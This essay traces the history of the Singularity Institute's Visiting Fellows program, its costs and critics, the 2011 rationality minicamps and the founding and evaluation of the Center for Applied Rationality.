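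All these people enjoyed themselves. Jonsson had never met anyone so smart or dedicated, several others said they had learned a great deal, and the fellow who wrote about Goodhart's law said the worst part of his month was the sourdough bread. But they had all chosen to come and to write about it, in some cases under an advertisement for the next round. A fellow who left early or learned little had much less reason to comment there. Blume gave the most useful criticism. He thought the program's main purpose was to make people more capable, more rational and more aware of how hard a problem existential risk is, and that another important goal was to start a community that would keep working on the problem. He thought it did this fairly well but needed better ways of making people disciplined and productive.

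### The handover to Jasen Murray

Salamon was still the contact for applicants on 19 May 2010. At the turn of the year a reader who planned to be in San Francisco from 9 January 2011 asked, in *Where in the world is the SIAI house?*, whether the house still existed. The program was then in temporary quarters while it moved from Santa Clara to Berkeley, and the person to write to was Jasen Murray. So Murray took over at some point in the second half of 2010, or a few weeks earlier. (The online copy of the December 2009 call also gives his address, but that is a later edit.)

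By February 2011 Murray was running the program, while Salamon and Shulman worked on getting the institute's ideas into academic publications. The fellows were trying to model what it would mean for an AI to be friendly, revising a decision theory that came from Less Wrong, and considering why we see no sign of alien civilisations and what this implies about humanity's chances of colonising the stars. This form of the program ended in March 2011, and a ten-week Rationality Boot Camp replaced it that summer.

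### Papers and costs

The institute had expected the fellows to produce more papers than they did. In December 2009 it announced a fundraising drive in which five sponsors, including Jonsson, would match up to $100,000 in donations. MIRI's *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* (2009) said that the money available for staff and Visiting Fellows limited the institute's work. Donors could choose which project to fund, and those who gave at least $1,000 could discuss new topics with Salamon. *SIAI Matching Challenge* (Alan, 2009) reproduced the budget for a paper on anthropic reasoning. The institute estimated that a conference paper took 1.25 months of one person's work, and raised this to 1.9 because the subject was broad. At $2,400 a month for a skilled researcher, labour came to $4,560, and travel and fees brought the total to $5,960.

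These figures proved far too optimistic. Reviewing the projects in 2011, Shulman admitted to a "substantial planning fallacy" about how easily skilled people could make progress on them through the fellows program and by other means. Two projects had led to conference papers in 2010, one on the coherence of human goals and one on the economics of software minds. A paper on containing a superintelligence was accepted by a conference that never took place. An outside author agreed to write on AI risk philanthropy but never did. The system for reporting progress to donors had also failed badly, though few donors had asked for a particular paper and most of the money went into general funds.

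Murray and others told Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell in a February 2011 interview that the program cost about $15,000 a month, according to his notes. That was $180,000 over a full year, more than a third of the institute's spending. Salamon earned $36,000 a year, the least of the four full-time employees listed. The notes are inconsistent about stipends. According to one sentence, every fellow received $1,500 a month on top of room and board, but according to another, only Murray and two researchers received that stipend.

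At the institute's own rates, $15,000 would pay for about six months of skilled research, enough for five conference papers. The program produced far fewer than five papers a month. The comparison is a little unfair, because many fellows were not skilled researchers and they spent much of their time on websites, the Summit and learning the subject. But it shows that papers alone could not justify the cost.

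The staff justified the program differently, saying it brought in interesting people for a few months and had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations". The institute's income over the previous year was between $500,000 and $700,000, of which $250,000 came from the investor Peter Thiel. If the program cost $180,000 that year, donations due to it would have had to make up about 40% to 70% of the institute's income from sources other than Thiel. This is possible if the program's earlier months were cheaper, or if the staff counted every gift from anyone who had stayed at the house. But Jonsson, for example, may have been ready to give before he visited.

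The program may also have attracted donors who never stayed there. Someone with no ties to the institute, who examined its tax filings in *SIAI* (2011), became interested in giving after reading about the fellows and the boot camp. *SIAI* judged 2009, the year the program began, more productive than 2008 and cheaper. The filings did not list the program's cost separately, so they don't show whether it was worth the money.

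### Karnofsky's doubts

Karnofsky was already sceptical of the institute before the conversation. In June 2010 he had written on GiveWell's blog (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and deserved serious discussion, but that he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. In February he told the staff that he accepted many of their controversial premises but doubted that they had the right team or approach.

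He judged them by whether they had achieved anything that many people attempt and few manage. He argued that a group with rare insight and rationality should be able to use them to produce patents, commercial products or notable publications, and he saw little of this. Their publications were in philosophy, which he thought was of questionable relevance. The people best placed to judge their arguments mostly seemed to ignore them, and few of the impressive speakers at the Summit explicitly endorsed the institute.

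The staff pointed to two backers, Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn had spent several days around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas without finding one. The staff blamed their thin record partly on changes of direction. Yudkowsky, for instance, had begun a programming language that might have impressed people but dropped it when he decided it was the wrong problem. They were also wary of publishing anything that might help others build an unsafe AI. Karnofsky suggested building harmless products, such as speech recognition or translation software, which would earn money and test the team's ability. The staff broadly disagreed but said they were still discussing it.

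Karnofsky had the stronger argument in this exchange. Tallinn's support shows that the team's arguments had persuaded a capable outsider. That is some evidence for the arguments, but very little for the team's ability to act on them. The staff conceded this when they called Karnofsky's view fair for an outsider and said they were working to prove themselves. They also told him they had no immediate plans for more funding, so he was not deciding whether to recommend them to new donors.

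Louie Helm, a former fellow who had since joined the staff, later wrote on Less Wrong that calling this an interview with the institute was a lie. Helm said that Karnofsky had picked Murray because both came from New York, that Murray did not know the organisation's plans or finances, and that no leader had seen the notes before publication. Karnofsky replied that he had asked Michael Vassar, the institute's president, whom to meet, and that Vassar had set him up with Murray. Justin Shovelain and a donor were also present. Afterwards Murray commented on the notes and asked Karnofsky to show them to Vassar and to Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, and both sent corrections. Helm thanked Karnofsky and said he had not known any of this.

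That shows the institute was able to give its side. Helm may still have been right that Murray was a poor choice to answer questions about money, given the confusion over stipends. Karnofsky did not list Salamon among those present, although she had recruited for the program and could have told him more about what it had achieved.

### What the fellows did next

If Blume was right about the program's purpose, what its fellows did afterwards is a fairer measure than the number of papers. Some stayed in the field. Helm took over computer work from Blume at the house in 2010, and Anissimov (2011), in *Interview with New MIRI Research Fellow Luke Muehlhauser*, mentions that he was on the institute's staff by September 2011. Sotala later published a survey of proposed responses to catastrophic AI risk with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

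It is harder to say how much of this the program caused. Sotala and Jonsson sought it out because they already cared about the subject, and they might have entered the field without it. The case for Salamon's influence is strongest with Blume, who was reading the essays mainly to learn about his own reasoning and left physics after she talked with him.

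## Teaching rationality, from the 2011 minicamp to CFAR

Blume had complained that the Visiting Fellows program lacked good ways to make people disciplined and productive. In September 2010, while the program was still running, Salamon published an essay on Less Wrong about why people so rarely pursue their goals well.

Salamon's *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010) was a reply to a reader called Lionhearted, who had asked why smart people spend so much time on half-useful activities. Lionhearted's example was a would-be comedian who wants nothing else in life and prepares by watching re-runs of a Garfield cartoon. Salamon thought such behaviour could be explained without a hidden fear of success. She compared it to an eight-year-old failing a calculus test because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides the child to the right ones. Most ways of pursuing a goal also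 work badly, and she guessed that neither evolution nor culture had pushed people hard enough towards the few that work well.

She granted that people have goals in a weak sense. They tell stories about them, choose activities that seem to fit, and sometimes feel glad or disappointed at the result. But she listed eight things that they do not do automatically:

1. Ask what they are trying to achieve.
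2. Ask how they could recognise success and measure progress towards it.
3. Become deeply curious about anything that would help.
4. Collect that information, for instance by asking how other people reached similar goals.
5. Try many methods, including unfamiliar ones, and record which of them work.
6. Spend most of their remaining effort on the best methods.
7. Check that they really want the goal, and settle their doubts in advance so that these don't keep draining their energy.
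8. Arrange their surroundings and company so that they stay motivated through frustration and temptation.

One of her examples was people who type for hours a day with two fingers and never try a typing tutor. Suppose such a person types for two hours a day at 30 words a minute, and 20 hours of practice would raise this to 50. The same amount of typing would then take 72 minutes, so after 25 days the person would have saved as much time as they spent practicing. The calculation is easy, but the typist has to think of doing it, measure their speed and find out how quickly other people improve, and nothing in their daily routine prompts them to.

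Salamon did not think pointing out the habits would be enough. She knew the glass floor of a tall building was safe, but knowing this did not change how she felt about standing on it. She thought she could change the feeling by walking across the floor often enough, and that people could train other motives in similar ways. She was "keen to train", and asked readers what had worked for them.

The essay explains bad habits well, but it gives little reason to think that a course can change them. Children learn calculus because their teachers already know a method that works, but nobody had shown that a method for becoming strategic existed. A frustrated commenter pointed out that few of the replies proposed solutions, and said that Less Wrong was "UTTERLY LOSING" to the self-help world at self-improvement. *Humans are not automatically strategic inner work edition* (2026) extends the essay's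 argument to people trying to improve their emotional lives.

The institute also had its own reason to want better reasoners. According to a New York Times article quoted in Issa Rice's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Yudkowsky had found over the years that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Salamon volunteered to work out how to overcome this.

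### The first minicamp

Her first attempt came about partly by luck, because the institute had rented a house in Berkeley for a longer summer course and the rental came with a free week at the start. In April 2011 Salamon announced a minicamp there from 28 May to 4 June. She taught it with Luke Muehlhauser, who was not yet on the institute's full-time staff, and Divia Melwani. The institute paid for tuition, room and board. It received 112 applications for just over 20 places and admitted 25 people.

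The plan was for 16 three-hour sessions, two a day, with eight on rationality, five on social effectiveness and three on existential risk. Participants would write out their goals, map their strengths and weaknesses as reasoners, and practise specific techniques. They would also study body language and fashion, with trips to clothes shops. This part of the course follows from the essay, in which Salamon argued that pursuing goals effectively should be part of what "rational" means.

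Salamon told applicants that a week was too short to learn rationality or how to prevent existential risks, but long enough to make a start. She also told them the institute was paying for the camp because it needed more capable people who could do research, fund it or influence others, and the Visiting Fellows program had suggested that bringing people together could produce them. When one reader, apparently still living at home, wondered how to describe the camp to his parents without making it sound like a cult, another suggested "Summer program at an AI think-tank".

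An organiser recalled, in the comments on Salamon's *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012), that many participants had liked an exercise on the value of information, meaning how much finding something out can be expected to improve a decision. Participants learned to calculate this value, then practised paying attention to how much was at stake, how long the effect would last and how often the situation would arise.

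Comparing salaries, which Salamon's essay says people neglect, is a good example. Suppose someone is about to accept a job, and a search would have a 20% chance of finding an equally good one that pays $5,000 a year more. The search is worth 20% of $5,000, or $1,000, for each year in the job. If the person stays for four years and the search takes five hours, it is worth $4,000, or $800 an hour. But if the person would take the first job whatever the search found, the information is worth nothing.

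Participants also practised Fermi calculations, which are quick estimates built from rough figures, like those Salamon made in 2009. One participant later used the technique to decide to graduate early. Such a calculation might compare a rough figure for another term's fees and lost wages with one for what the extra courses would add to later earnings. If the first figure is several times the second, more precise figures are unlikely to change the decision.

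The same participant took up rejection therapy, in which people deliberately make requests that others will probably refuse, until refusal no longer frightens them. The participant reported feeling much more confident and saving over $1,000 that summer by negotiating. Of the three techniques, this one is closest to walking across the glass floor because it works directly on a feeling, while the other two help only someone who remembers to use them.

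### The Rationality Boot Camp

The institute had rented the house for a longer course, the ten-week Rationality Boot Camp, which Jasen Murray ran from mid-June to August. The camp had room for ten participants.

Yudkowsky considered the boot camp less successful than the minicamp. One attendee suggested that because only people with a whole summer free could come, they were younger and had less going on in their lives. The attendee added that living and eating together in a crowded house was fun for a week but unpleasant after several. Another commenter replied that this might explain why people enjoyed the boot camp less, but not why they would learn less, since younger people with fewer commitments should, if anything, gain more from the training. The commenter concluded that the institute was measuring success by how "awesome" everyone found a course.

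A staff member said the explanation involved some managers doing worse than others, but did not want to go into detail. Differences in management may well have affected how much people learned. But the institute had published no measure of learning for either course, and the boot camp lasted ten times as long as the minicamp, whose shorter format the institute chose to repeat.

### Barta's objection

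In an August 2011 fundraising appeal, the institute listed a "wildly successful" minicamp among its achievements. Silas Barta, a Less Wrong regular, objected that the only evidence he had seen was the institute's word and a few participants' accounts. He asked how anyone would know if the camp had failed.

Salamon answered with the results of an anonymous survey from the last day. On a scale from zero to ten, participants gave an average of 9.3 for being glad they came, and 6.9 for whether their lives would go significantly differently because of it. For three of the things the camp taught, the survey covered both improvement and motivation:

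| Skill | Average score for improvement | Average score for increased motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Forming accurate beliefs | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| Changing one's emotions and dispositions | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| Social skills | 7.2 | 7.7 |

All three scores are higher for motivation than for improvement. This fits the camp's promise of only a start, but motivation can fade quickly once people go home. A former Visiting Fellow wrote that staying at the house had also felt life-changing, but that most of the effects had worn off within months.

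A commenter on *Mini-camp was indeed awesome, and so was Luke (just add Bayes)* used the probability theory that the camp taught to show that glowing reviews are weak evidence that a course works. The commenter noted that almost every self-help camp gets them, which a search for testimonials from Christian retreats would confirm. If 20 courses in 100 have lasting effects, and 95% of those and 80% of the rest get glowing reviews, then 19 effective courses and 64 ineffective ones get them. A course with glowing reviews therefore has a 19 in 83 chance of being effective, or 23%, which is only slightly higher than the 20% chance before considering its reviews.

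Salamon conceded much of this. She said that by success she meant something like a successful party or conference, and that it would be "a weird call from this data" to say the camp had created a new kind of rationalist. She was relying on a longer survey, covering income, happiness, anxiety and friendships, for evidence of lasting effects. Participants and a comparison group had already filled it in and would do so again after a year.

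The comparison group consisted of applicants who had passed the first screening but not the final one. A reader objected that the institute had picked the people it thought most promising, who might do better even without a camp. Salamon agreed this was a weakness. She and her colleagues had discussed admitting people at random, but for a first attempt they took the 25 they most wanted. They had noted which rejected applicants came closest to admission, so they could check whether these looked more like the participants or the other rejects. This was a sensible precaution, but there were too few near misses to provide much evidence.

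Muehlhauser said it was too early for measurable results, and that publishing more data would take staff time the institute did not have. Barta replied that if he had to wait for evidence, the institute should also wait to call the camp a success. He was right about the wording, because donors would take "wildly successful" to mean more than that participants enjoyed the camp.

The promised comparison seems never to have appeared. In 2012 a staff member announced that a participant had volunteered and was doing the minicamp's one-year follow-up. The staff member then corrected this, saying that the volunteer was following up the boot camp and that the minicamp's follow-up would have to wait until the institute hired an assistant. CFAR's later list of its before-and-after surveys begins with the camps of summer 2012.

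### Founding CFAR

By the time Barta objected, the institute was already planning to hand over its courses. Its strategic plan of August 2011 called for a new organisation to teach rationality. A legal shell for one already existed, a nonprofit called the Feynman Foundation, whose founding papers date from 18 July, during the boot camp. CFAR later explained that some people had filed for it "just in case", before anyone had decided to start an organisation, because charitable status takes a long time to get.

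MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012) attributed the split to the "branding confusion" caused by doing both AI risk research and rationality education, and to the institute's wish to concentrate on research. Salamon and Yudkowsky were planning what they then called the "Rationality Org", and the staff were testing lessons on different groups and revising them. The institute also expected the new body to bring significant funding to existential risk work, so the founders did not intend a complete break. Years later, someone who joined in early 2012 recalled that the plan by then was to rely on the institute's support at first and become independent within months.

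The organisers, by then calling themselves the Rationality Group, still needed better exercises. On 29 March 2012 Yudkowsky invited Less Wrong readers to invent some, with prizes for the best. The first skills he asked about included judging actions by their consequences and being specific. The group later awarded several prizes.

The same day, Salamon announced three more minicamps in the Bay Area: 11–13 May, 22–24 June and 21–28 July. The instructors were Salamon, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Julia Galef, Andrew Critch and Michael Smith. This time participants had to pay, $650 for a short camp and $1,500 for the long one, but Salamon said the fees would not cover the costs. If 25 people paid in full, a short camp would bring in $16,250. Four nights' lodging and meals, at $90 per person per night, would cost $9,000. That would leave $7,250, less than half of the $15,000 needed to pay five staff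 $3,000 each for a month's preparation.

A reader who thought well of the camps warned that the announcement would remind outsiders of a multilevel marketing seminar or a Christian retreat, and asked for a cost breakdown and a sample exercise. Another asked to see negative comments, and an organiser posted the complaints from the 2011 exit survey. Salamon agreed that the format was that of an ordinary workshop and said only the content was different. She wondered whether she had misled people by including the testimonials and survey scores, and advised anyone who wanted proof that a camp would change their life to wait for a later year.

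Some participants who had been home for months also gave encouraging reports. One from 2011 wrote that he dressed better and felt more relaxed among strangers. His wife had decided that she wanted children, which he had never wanted, so he tried to change his feelings by spending enjoyable time around them. He said it worked. Salamon's essay had described this kind of training. He added that many of his actions still did not match his beliefs.

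MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012), published on 8 May, announced the final name, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). The Feynman Foundation legally took this name on 10 July, between the second and third camps. In August the staff helped run a first summer camp for high school students with exceptional mathematical ability. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) described CFAR as "now-separate".

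EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* lists Salamon, Galef, Smith and Critch as the founders. Salamon had worked at the institute for four years and had run the first minicamp. Galef, who became president, was a blogger and podcaster. Critch was a mathematician with a doctorate, and Smith had a doctorate in mathematics education. A sceptic in the comments on CFAR's *Why CFAR?* (2013) thought these were weak credentials for teaching people to be successful, and would have preferred accomplished scientists, inventors or entrepreneurs. Another commenter replied that CFAR was creating a new subject, so it was unclear what a track record in it would look like. This is a fair defence of new teachers, but it makes measuring what their students learn even more important.

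### The randomised trial of 2012

CFAR tried to measure this by deciding admission at random for some applicants to the summer 2012 camps, which removed the main weakness of the 2011 comparison. Fifteen people got places and 17 were in the control group. Both groups filled in surveys beforehand and again about a year later, and their friends filled in surveys about them. Before the camps, staff also interviewed applicants on intellectual topics and scored how well they reasoned. The scoring proved unreliable and took a lot of work, so staff did not repeat the interviews afterwards, and the trial lost what was probably its most direct measure of reasoning.

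The results were mostly negative. CFAR reported in *Why CFAR?* that income, happiness and exercise "did not visibly trend upward" after a year. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys mentions two positive findings from the trial: participants became more emotionally stable and gained in self-efficacy, the belief that one can handle problems.

With so few people, neither kind of result means much. A simple comparison of final scores between groups of 15 and 17 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the training moves the average person by about one standard deviation, from the middle of the group to around the 84th percentile. Few courses of any kind have that large an effect. The positive findings are doubtful because the surveys covered many outcomes, and about one comparison in twenty will look significant by the usual standard even if a course does nothing.

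When a potential donor asked how CFAR would respond to the negative results, it replied that it had expected most of the results to be negative and had run the trial to find out which effects were worth testing properly. Another reader found it strange to measure things without expecting them to improve. The trial was a reasonable pilot, but a pilot is useful mainly if a larger trial follows, and CFAR's next big study had no control group.

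For that study, Keys surveyed people before four-day workshops held between February 2014 and April 2015, and again about a year later. Of 196 people, 135 answered both times. Emotional stability and self-efficacy rose again, by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations. Happiness rose by 0.19, an effect far too small for the 2012 trial to detect reliably. Income did not change. Some of the improvement may have come from people growing older or having signed up at a low point in their lives.

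The study provides the least evidence about reasoning itself. One of its few tests of reasoning was a puzzle in which Jack, who is married, looks at Anne, and Anne looks at George, who is unmarried. Participants were asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married, but seeing this requires considering both cases. The share who answered correctly rose from 34% before the workshops to 43% after, a difference that could easily be chance. There is therefore better evidence that the training made people feel more capable than that it improved their reasoning.

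CFAR was slow to publish the trial. At the end of 2013 it promised to post full details on its blog soon. CFAR was still putting them together after the 2015 study came out, and admitted it should have shared them earlier. A member of the original comparison group said the delay made the newer results harder to trust.

### General skills or AI safety

In *Why CFAR?*, the organisation said its long-term goal was to create people "who can and will solve important problems", whatever those problems turned out to be. These people would need to be competent, form accurate beliefs and want to do good. One commenter saw this as a hedge for MIRI, because if MIRI's whole mission was mistaken, CFAR's graduates would notice and do something better.

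The two purposes are hard to combine. Instructors who want students to judge for themselves have to accept that some may decide AI risk is unimportant, but they have a reason to prefer a particular answer if the course is also meant to bring people and money to AI safety. CFAR moved towards the second purpose in December 2016, when Salamon published posts on its new focus on AI safety. She became CFAR's president at about the same time.

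The COVID-19 pandemic stopped most of CFAR's public work in 2020. Around 2022 Duncan Sabien, a former CFAR staff member, wrote that for two years the organization had done too little to show whether it was a route into MIRI. Salamon agreed, but predicted that it would not be the same sort of route in future.
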